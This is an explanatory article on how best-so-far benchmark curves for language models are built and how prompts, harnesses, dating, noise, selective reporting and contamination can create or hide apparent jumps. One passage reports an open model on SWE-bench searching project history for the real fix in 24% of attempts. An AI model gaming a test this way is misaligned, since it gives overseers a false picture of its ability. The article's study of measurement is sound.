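# Best-so-far benchmark curves for language models, and what jumps after a landmark model show about progress

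## What is a best-so-far accuracy curve?

A best-so-far curve shows the highest score that any AI model has reached on a given test, plotted over time. The line rises each time a new model beats the record. Machine-learning researchers call the current record the "state of the art", or SOTA. In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) describes it as the present top position in a ranking of models. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual report on AI, observed that most measures of technical progress show how the best system at each date performs on a fixed test.

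People often use these curves to explain progress as well as to record which model was ahead. They pick a well-known landmark model, look at how far scores rose afterwards, and credit the rise to a technique that developers adopted in the meantime. For language models, the landmark is often GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, and the technique is often reinforcement learning from human feedback. Whether a curve can support that explanation depends a good deal on the data it includes.

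### Scores, chance and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. The simplest scoring rule is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A score also depends on the evaluation protocol, which is how researchers test the model. The protocol covers the prompt, any solved examples in it, the tools available, the number of attempts and the method of scoring.

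The useful range of accuracy is narrower than 0% to 100%, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On a test with four choices per question, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a model at 31% is only six points above this chance level. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that the chance level varies between tests. It is 50% when there are two equally common answers, but differs when one is more common. Models can also score below chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-choice science questions. This happened because answers that did not follow the required format got no credit, so the score partly measured formatting.

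The ceiling is the highest score that a model could realistically reach. It is often below 100% because the answer key is wrong for some questions. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical error in that gap. They use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a benchmark where the top five models all scored about 40% would also rate as saturated. They also scale down the size of large tests, treating 10,000 questions as if there were 100, which makes a given gap look less certain. The 29 benchmarks therefore separate the current leaders poorly, but models have not necessarily mastered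 them.

### The curve as a running maximum

Suppose that model i has release date dᵢ and score sᵢ. The best-so-far score at date t is

R(t) = max { sᵢ : dᵢ ≤ t }

or in words, the highest score among all the models released by that date. R(t) can never fall. As time passes, new models join the set and none leave it, and adding a number to a set cannot lower its maximum. Between records nothing changes and the line stays flat; on the day a better model comes out, it goes straight up. That is why the graph looks like a staircase. Each single rise is a step.

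An invented benchmark with four choices per question, and six invented models, will do for an example.

| Model | Release | Accuracy | New record? | Best so far | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2020 | 31% | Yes (first result) | 31% | – |
| B | August 2020 | 29% | No | 31% | – |
| C | February 2021 | 44% | Yes | 44% | +13 points |
| D | November 2021 | 60% | Yes | 60% | +16 points |
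| E | June 2022 | 58% | No | 60% | – |
| F | March 2023 | 86% | Yes | 86% | +26 points |

The curve stays at 31% for thirteen months, at 44% for nine months and at 60% for sixteen months, then jumps to 86%. Four models set records, although A's score counts as a record only because it is the first result.

Someone who saw only the staircase would not know that B and E existed. If E were a tenth the size of D, its 58% would be real progress, but a running maximum would not show it. Ott and colleagues similarly note that models below the record may be cheaper to run or easier to interpret. D may also have outscored E by chance. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, so a two-point difference is too small to show which model is better.

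A larger omission is how developers built each model. Between D and F, they may have changed the size, training data, training method and prompt all at once, and the chart would still show one rise of 26 points. Each point records only a date and a score, so explaining the rise requires other information.

If a published record goes down, someone's list of results is incomplete. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, gives an example from research on models that work with networks such as molecules. According to several papers, the best score on a benchmark named ENZYMES dropped. Ritzert treats this as an extreme example of a common fault, in which researchers compare a new method with a weak result for an old one. Of the papers Ritzert analysed, 67.1% included at least one method for which another paper had already reported a significantly better score. If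 the baseline, the score from which a gain is measured, is too low, the gain looks bigger than it was. A complete best-so-far curve guards against this because it shows the real record to measure from.

### The shapes that real curves take

Ott and colleagues studied such curves for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from research papers. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, about half, had results from three or more dates, and the rest barely have a curve.

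Benchmarks use different scales, so the researchers needed a common way to express the size of a step. They called the first reported result on a benchmark the anchor, and defined the relative improvement of each later record as

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (last record − anchor)

where Rᵢ is the new record and Rᵢ₋₁ the one before it. In the invented example the anchor is 31% and the last record 86%, a total rise of 55 points. C's step is then 13/55, or 24% of the whole, D's is 29% and F's is 47%.

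These shares always add up to one. They show how the total gain on a benchmark splits among its steps, but not how large that gain was. If a benchmark rose from 90% to 91% in a single step, that step would get the full score of 1. The shares also change when a later model sets a new record. Before F came out, D's step made up 55% of a total rise of 29 points, but once F was included, its share fell to 29%. The formula is therefore better for describing past progress than for judging a recent record. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a point is harder to gain near the ceiling than in the middle of the range. Analysts often handle this with log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

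To study shapes, Ott and colleagues kept only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since one benchmark may have several scoring rules and each has its own curve. They then used a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar items, to sort the curves into three clusters:

- 460 curves (43%) show fairly steady growth. ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, is the researchers' example.
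- 378 curves (35%) rise early and then flatten out, as on UCF101, a test of recognising human actions in video.
- 241 curves (22%) stay flat or nearly flat for a long time and then shoot up.

A curve may go flat because the technology has stalled, because the benchmark has hit its ceiling, or because researchers have lost interest and stopped reporting results. It looks the same in each case. Akhtar and colleagues make a related distinction between saturation and what they call stagnation, where the top models are indistinguishable but still well short of the ceiling. Scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again when developers find a new approach.

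The 241 late bursts matter most for interpreting a jump. If more than a fifth of curves contain a late burst, a sudden rise on a single benchmark is fairly weak evidence that the model behind it was exceptional. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress measured this way is rather unpredictable and prone to bursts.

Some of those bursts may come from missing data. The researchers checked how complete Papers With Code was by sampling 365 papers that cited any of 20 benchmarks. Fourteen of them reported new records, which implied about 291 such papers in the full set of 7,595. The website had records from 95, roughly one third of that estimate. Because only fourteen papers support the estimate, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths. Even at the upper end, many records are missing, and a missing record can merge two steps into one. If C were missing from the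 invented example, the curve would stay at 31% for 22 months and then jump 29 points.

Ott and colleagues used data exported in July 2022, so their study doesn't cover GPT-4 or later models. On language benchmarks, they found that large relative improvements clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. As one possible explanation, they suggest that language abilities got a boost in those years while benchmark scores still had room to rise. If they are right, the curves were already rising quickly before GPT-3, the usual landmark.

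### Who has kept the records

Papers With Code was for years the main source for such curves. It started in 2018 as a community project, let both authors and third parties submit results, and joined Facebook AI in 2019 with a promise to remain neutral and open, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). The site disappeared in mid-2025, in July according to Coursera. López-Moreno and colleagues write that some of the information, including historical benchmark tables, is not fully recoverable, while Coursera says the data remains public. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a set of evaluation tables, so at least part of the old record survives, though people can no longer add to it.

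In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee relaunched the site under its old name. A week later, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reported about 3,000 results.

Collecting results has also become harder. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a shift from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, in which model builders highlight a selection of benchmarks. Anyone who relies on those posts to compile a record is limited to the results the builders chose to highlight.

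The AI Index, a yearly survey, has plotted the best scores on selected benchmarks. For two problems in automated logic, its 2021 edition also tried a method that credited each system with a share of what a group of systems had achieved together. A plain best-so-far curve instead credits each increase entirely to the model that set the new best score.

Epoch AI (2024) launched its benchmarking hub on 27 November 2024. The hub combines scores from outside leaderboards with results from tests that Epoch AI runs itself under consistent, published settings. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in testing methods. A curve that mixed the two sources could rise by ten percentage points without a new model.

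In its own tests for the hub, Epoch AI uses only the chat or instruction-following version of each model. Readers therefore can't use those runs to compare a model before and after it was trained to follow instructions, which they would need to do to judge how much credit that training deserves.

### GPT-3 and the training methods that followed

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. A base model has had only this training, so it continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. For example, if a user gives it an article and asks for a summary, it may just continue the article.

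GPT-3 was a base model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far more than its predecessors had. OpenAI's researchers drew attention to how much it could do with few-shot prompting, in which the user gives the model a few solved examples in the prompt, say five multiple-choice questions with their answers, followed by a sixth for it to answer. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Until then, researchers had usually trained a model further on thousands of examples of a task before testing it, so a few-shot score and an older score on the same benchmark may come from models that received very different amounts of help.

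Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Developers collect example inputs, pair each with the output they want, and train the model further on the pairs. The examples may all come from one narrow task, or they may cover many kinds of request so that the model learns to follow instructions in general.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several outputs for the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train the model towards the kind of output people prefer. This is useful where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. OpenAI applied supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF to versions of GPT-3, and published the result in early 2022 as InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and GPT-4, which also had RLHF, in March 2023. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in its base model as well as its later training, so the difference between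 their scores doesn't measure the effect of RLHF alone.

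## Which choices in drawing the curve can create or hide a step?

Anyone who draws a best-so-far curve must decide which models to include, what date to give each one, and which score to plot when a model has several on the same benchmark. These choices can add or remove a step in the curve without any change in the models.

### How researchers test the model

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, ran OpenAI's models on more than 20 benchmarks under consistent settings. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in words. The prompt always contained eight solved examples. When the examples gave only the answers, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 45.7%. When they also showed the working, so that the model wrote out its own, it scored 92.1%. Older models gained a lot too:

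| Model | Answers only | Written working |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (a base model) | 18.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 39.1% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 45.7% | 92.1% |

GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 Turbo by 6.6 points when both give only answers, and by 13.9 when both write out their working. A chart that combined GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer-only score with GPT-4's score with written working would show a step of 53 points, and at least 39 of them would come from the difference in prompts. But written working lowered GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, from 83.7% to 82.2%.

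Even the labels in a prompt can change a model's score. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 74.0% on a trivia test when the prompt labelled only the answers, but 55.5% when the prompt had "Q" before each question and "A" before each answer. GPT-4's score changed by only 0.3 points.

The number of attempts allowed per problem can change which model holds the record. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 solved 66.3% with one attempt per problem, more than any earlier model that Zheng and colleagues compared. When they allowed 100 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests, GPT-4 solved 82.9% and the older code-davinci-002 solved 91.5%. The best-so-far curve therefore has a step at GPT-4 when models get one attempt, but not when they get 100.

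Many newer benchmarks test models over a long series of actions, so the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its memory, is important. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model must record anything it will need later in visible notes. The adapted harness uses features of OpenAI's software to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one.

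Reasoning effort also mattered, but mainly in the standard harness, where the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. In the adapted harness, the score was between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, so the two curves have different record holders.

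When GPT-6 Astra came out, many news reports compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW did too, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, so the step in a best-so-far curve is at most 32.5 points, about a third of the 92-point gap in the news reports.

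People disagree about which harness is fairer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official setup held Sol back by discarding the model's private reasoning after each move and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing two settings to prevent this raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded that general settings open to all customers were acceptable if testers reported them along with the cost, but that harnesses built specially for the benchmark were not.

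Either harness can produce a useful curve if the analyst also uses it for the older models. Switching to the adapted harness for Astra while leaving Sol at 7.8% exaggerates the step between them, because Sol would have scored higher on the adapted harness too.

### Which models count, and from when

A model's date may be the day its developer announced it, the day people could first use it, or the day its training ended. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it in March 2023. Such gaps can change the order of the models. In the invented example above, C made a step of 13 points in February 2021 and D made one of 16 points in November. Suppose D's training had ended in December 2020 and C's in January 2021. On a curve dated by the end of training, D comes first, C sets no record, and the two steps merge into one of 29 points. Release dates better show what people could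 use, while training dates are closer to when developers made the improvement.

It is hard to choose a date for a score from a later test of an old model. If an analyst plots OpenAI's new 38.3% score for Sol at the model's release date, an earlier part of the curve rises. If they plot it at the test date, the curve may show a new step even though no new model was released.

One name can also cover several models. In September 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested a fixed June version of GPT-4 and the version on OpenAI's website, which the company could update at any time. The fixed version solved 66.4% of HumanEval and the website version 84.8%. A chart with only one entry for GPT-4, dated March 2023, must either leave out the higher score or show it months too early. Updates can also lower scores. On a multilingual version of GSM8K, GPT-4's score fell from 82.2% for the March version to 68.7%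 for the June version, but a running maximum would keep the March score.

Developers' self-reported scores may change after a launch. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. One was the score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Using 78% as the baseline instead of 87.8% would have made Astra's gain look almost ten points larger. Other edits raised two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark.

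Independent tests avoid this problem and can treat all models alike. But Lambert points out in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that developers train leading models in their own harnesses, so a test in a different one may understate what the models can do. Time limits also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, allowing three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points.

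Including unreleased models moves some steps earlier, but outsiders usually can't check those models' scores. It also isn't always clear whether a score comes from a released model. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version that differed from the public one. Yann LeCun later said that the company had fudged the results, according to TNW.

### Turning the scores into a line

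Analysts who want to fit a trend have several ways to prepare the same scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four, which the invented example can illustrate:

- Record at release keeps only the models that beat every earlier one. This leaves A, C, D and F.
- Named releases keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and drops minor variants. A main release counts even if it sets no record, so B and E might stay in.
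- Daily maximum gives each day the best score so far. This is the usual staircase.
- Daily interpolated draws a straight line from each record to the next. It gives about 80% for November 2022, when the best released model was still at 60%.

Interpolation removes the steps, so F's jump of 26 points becomes a climb of about 1.6 points a month. Because the method uses F's score to fill in the months before F existed, it can't show what was possible with the models of the time.

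Epoch AI draws a straight line between records because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point every month, and the company releases its latest version once a year. The public record matches the internal model at each release and falls up to 12 points behind before the next, so the average gap is six points. If the company switches to a release every two months, the average gap shrinks to one point. The daily maximum gains five extra points around the time of the switch, and a trend line fitted across the switch will be steeper, even though the internal model improved at the same rate throughout. A straight line between the records avoids this because it rises by one point a month both before and after the switch.

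Frequent releases affect the two methods with one data point per model differently, because a busy period supplies more points and so has more influence on the fitted line. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four methods, including a recent speed-up on three of its four measures of capability.

### Luck in the best score

Picking the highest score creates a bias even when every model takes the same test under the same conditions. A benchmark is only a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked, so a model's score will differ by chance from its true accuracy. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is

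SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 70% and take a 200-question test, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. Each model is about as likely to score above 70% as below it, but the highest of the 20 scores will almost certainly be above 70%. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 6 points, above the true accuracy. The best-so-far curve would then end at about 76%, although every model's true accuracy is 70%.

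The bias grows with the number of models and shrinks with the length of the test:

| Equally good models | Expected best score, 200 questions | Expected best score, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 71.2% |
| 20 | 76.1% | 71.9% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 72.6% |

If the 20 models came out one after another, they would set between three and four records on average, counting the first. The chart would appear to show early progress followed by a slowdown.

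Real models answer the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together without favoring any one of them. If the correlation were 0.5, the best score would be about 4.3 points too high on average, rather than 6.

Luck can also hide a real step. A new model with a true accuracy of 74% is better than all 20 others, but it would beat a record of 76% only about one time in four.

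Scores also vary by chance because models usually pick their words partly at random. Lambert reports that when researchers ran the same tests three times on each of 14 models, the standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA but only 0.22 on MMLU. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Lambert's rule is to treat a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise.

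### Publishing the best of several versions

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the highest score. Outsiders can't tell how much this inflates the score, because the developer doesn't disclose how many versions it tested. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site uses these votes to rate each model.

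The researchers used data from two million comparisons and 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. In a sample collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before launching Llama 4, and ten that Google had tested.

Singh and colleagues also noticed how quickly the lead could change. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th, and another Google model on the 21st. They think a company is unlikely to take the lead twice in a week without testing several versions at once. On a best-so-far curve, these changes could appear as three steps in eight days.

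To test how much a second try could raise a model's rating, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to the site. One received a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. In a more realistic trial, two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The size of the usual gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which operates the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more people vote. It adds that any developer may test several versions, that doing so helps developers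 find their best model, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

The overlap means that the 17-point gap was probably luck, but published ratings could still be biased, because a developer who publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from that luck. Simon Willison, a software developer, complained that the site's first replies avoided the question of companies hiding their lower scores.

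LMArena's better argument is that new votes gradually correct a lucky rating. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena plans to label the rating provisional until 2,000 more votes come in. A benchmark with fixed questions has no such correction, so a lucky record can stand until a better model beats it. The same is true of a chart of Arena ratings if the analyst saves each rating on launch day and never updates it.

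### Questions the model has seen before

A model may also score well because the test questions were in its training data. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train on so much internet text that they can include the questions by accident. Researchers check for such leaks by searching the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. Lambert reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an open language model, found that popular training datasets overlapped with the benchmarks HumanEval, MATH and TruthfulQA.

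An overlap between the training data and the test questions is evidence that a model could have memorised some answers, but it isn't enough to work out how many points the model gained from them. Researchers can estimate the gain by rewriting the questions, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the rewritten questions.

Researchers trained Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, using random rewards. Scores improved even though the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. Lambert takes this as another sign that the base model had already seen the test questions. It is less direct evidence than a text match, because even random rewards might bring out skills that the model already had.

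Some models find the answers during the test. In SWE-bench, models must fix bugs in real software projects, and the files they receive may include the project's history. According to Lambert, one open model searched that history for the actual fix in 24% of its attempts.

The curve can show a step when a developer first trains on text that includes the benchmark's questions. Later models trained on similar text may keep the gain, which makes it look like a lasting improvement. Training on similar questions can raise scores even if the exact ones never leak. Singh and colleagues found that using more Arena data in training raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

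Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against leaks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports record scores only on private and semi-private task sets to reduce this risk. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping questions private had little effect on whether a benchmark became saturated, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation is also an indirect sign of leaks, since models can reach the top score on a secret test by getting better at the task.

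## How can a real jump be told from ordinary progress?

Every new record makes a step in a best-so-far curve, so a step alone is no sign of unusual progress. A step is unusually large when it puts the curve well above where the earlier trend would have been by that date. The slope has increased if later models keep raising the record faster than before.

It can take years to tell a large step from a change of slope. Suppose the record on some scale has been rising by one unit a year. A new model might add two extra units at once, after which progress returns to one unit a year. Alternatively, there might be no jump, but the pace might double to two units a year. Two years later, both curves would be two units above the old trend. By the end of the third year, the curve that jumped would still be two units above it, while the faster one would be three units above.

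### From points to log-odds

The size of a step also depends on the scale. In the invented six-model example, the steps seem to grow, and the pace seems to increase after the first year, from 12 points a year to about 20.

Part of each score is guesswork. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four choices for the rest, its expected accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

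k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

so model A's 31% means that it knew about 8% of the answers.

Converting a score k, written as a fraction, to log-odds, ln(k / (1 − k)), allows for points being harder to gain near the ends of the range. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 because it halves the errors.

| Record | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Log-odds | Step in log-odds | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
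|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 8.0% | −2.44 | – | – | – |
| C | 44% | 25.3% | −1.08 | 1.36 | 12 | 1.26 |
| D | 60% | 46.7% | −0.13 | 0.95 | 21 | 1.26 |
| F | 86% | 81.3% | 1.47 | 1.61 | 20 | 1.20 |

The speed-up disappears when scores are measured in log-odds. The record rises by 1.2 to 1.3 a year throughout, and F's big step is about equal to 16 months of ordinary progress.

Small errors in scores at either end of the range could change this result. On a 200-question test, a score near 31% has a standard error of about three points. If A had scored 28%, the pace in the first period would have been 1.9 log-odds a year, and progress would appear to have slowed since. The log-odds are undefined for scores of 25% or less.

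Errors in a benchmark's answer key can limit even a perfect model to a score below 100%. If that ceiling is 90%, the correction divides by 0.65 instead of 0.75, and the yearly pace becomes 1.3, then 1.4, then 1.9, so the same four scores now show a speed-up. Epoch AI corrects for both guessing and this ceiling in its index for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, by dividing the score above guessing by the distance from guessing to the highest attainable score. The result is only as accurate as the estimate of the ceiling.

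### How many years early?

Log-odds put steps on a more even scale, but they don't show whether a step of 1.61 is surprising. For that, the analyst has to compare it with the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a measure that the group, which researches the future of AI, developed for technologies of all kinds:

years early = (new record − old record) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the old record)

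Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now jumps to 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

In the six-model example, the record rose by 29 points in the 22 months from A to D. At that pace, F's 26-point gain would have taken 20 months. It took 16, so F was about four months early. Measured in log-odds, F was slightly late. D was seven months early in points and exactly on time in log-odds. C has no result on either scale, because the measure needs at least two earlier records to define a trend.

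In this example, the climb from 60% to 100% would take two and a half years at the earlier pace, so even a perfect score could not have been ten years early. The ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges, whose records go back centuries and have no fixed maximum. Counting how many months early a score came is more useful for a benchmark.

The choice of metric matters for real benchmarks too. AlexNet, a neural network that many people regard as a landmark, won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition with an error rate of 16.4%. Every team in the previous two years had got at least 25% wrong. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this jump equalled three years of earlier progress in the raw error rate, four in the logarithm of the error rate, and six in one divided by the error rate. AI Impacts finds steady trends in the last two measures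 more plausible, since going from 2% to 1% should be harder than going from 50% to 49%. But the competition was only two years old, so nobody could tell which shape the trend had.

Even with a longer record, the size of a jump depends on the trend assumed for earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was far larger than any ship before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If they had been following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens even faster, it was 11 or 13 years early, depending on how size is measured.

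AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to a researcher's judgement. Its researchers normally assume a straight line or an exponential, and switch to a faster trend only after two jumps in a row. They also judge whether each jump clearly breaks with an established trend, or whether the earlier data were too sparse or messy to make the jump surprising. Across 38 trends they found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, but only 20 clear breaks. They looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so even the count of 20 is weak evidence of how common clear breaks are elsewhere.

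In some of these histories, the slope also changes. In 1987, a new superconductor raised the record temperature for superconductivity to a level 140 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the yearly rise went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Land speed records sped up without any such jump, so a search for large jumps alone would have missed the change. Around the arrival of jet-propelled vehicles, the yearly rise in the record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all of them.

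### Pooling benchmarks into one index

Most language-model benchmarks reach their ceiling too soon to establish a long trend. A capability index gets round this by combining many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

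The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and is steep if the questions are all about equally hard. Since σ is the inverse of the log-odds function, the log-odds of a score rise linearly with capability under this formula.

Models with scores on both an easy and a hard benchmark put the two on a common scale. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 1. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, for a capability of 2, and 27% on the hard one. A model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 3. A new model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark therefore has a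 capability of 3, two units above the old model, even though the old and new models have no benchmark in common. If the hard benchmark's slope is also unknown, estimating its slope and difficulty takes at least two shared models.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models link the others poorly.

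The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-5 scores about 2.65 on that scale and about 150 on Epoch AI's published index, which uses a different scale. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

A single index score can't capture everything about a model. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the index predicts on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse than it predicts on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. If a new model is especially good at programming, its index score will depend partly on how many programming benchmarks the index includes.

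Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain. When almost every model scores near zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve, where even a large difference in difficulty would barely change them. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

### Are the units equal?

Saying that progress sped up assumes that a unit of progress was the same size last year as this year. Temperature has equal units, since each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most benchmark scores don't have them. A benchmark's designers choose its tasks, and if many are of similar difficulty, a small improvement in a model can produce a large jump in its score.

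According to the essay, FrontierMath has 300 problems, so a 20-point jump means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems required. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking which problems the model solved.

An index doesn't remove this difficulty. If every capability C in a fitted index is replaced with eᶜ, and each benchmark's curve is adjusted to compensate, every predicted score stays the same, but a straight line over time becomes an exponential. No one can tell from the scores which version is right. Analysts get equal units only by assuming that all benchmarks' curves have the same shape, apart from shifts and stretches. It is hard to see why that should hold for chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks alike.

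Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against the sigmoid's 86.4%, which suggests the exact formula may not matter much. But they changed the shape for all benchmarks at once, so the test doesn't show whether different benchmarks need different shapes.

Even a measure with natural units, such as hours, may not measure ability in equal steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with 50% success. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, each doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined, so a plot in hours grows ever steeper. On a logarithmic scale, the same progress is a straight line. Someone still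 has to judge which scale better represents ability.

An index can be useful for prediction even if its units have no deeper meaning. If an index's trend has been straight for years and then bends upwards, people who extended the old line will have predicted benchmark scores that are too low. They can check this against real scores, whatever "capability" means. The index also correlates with METR's time horizon, a measure from outside the index. Ho and colleagues used some of the models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the others for validation. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

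That agreement deserves more weight the more independent the measures are. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the index is more likely to show it than the logarithm of time horizon, because its data are more numerous and varied. The Forum essay argues, however, that benchmarks resemble one another, so twenty that show the same trend may be worth only about three independent observations. The time-horizon tasks, which mostly involve software, are also similar to many benchmarks in the index, so both measures could be distorted in the same way.

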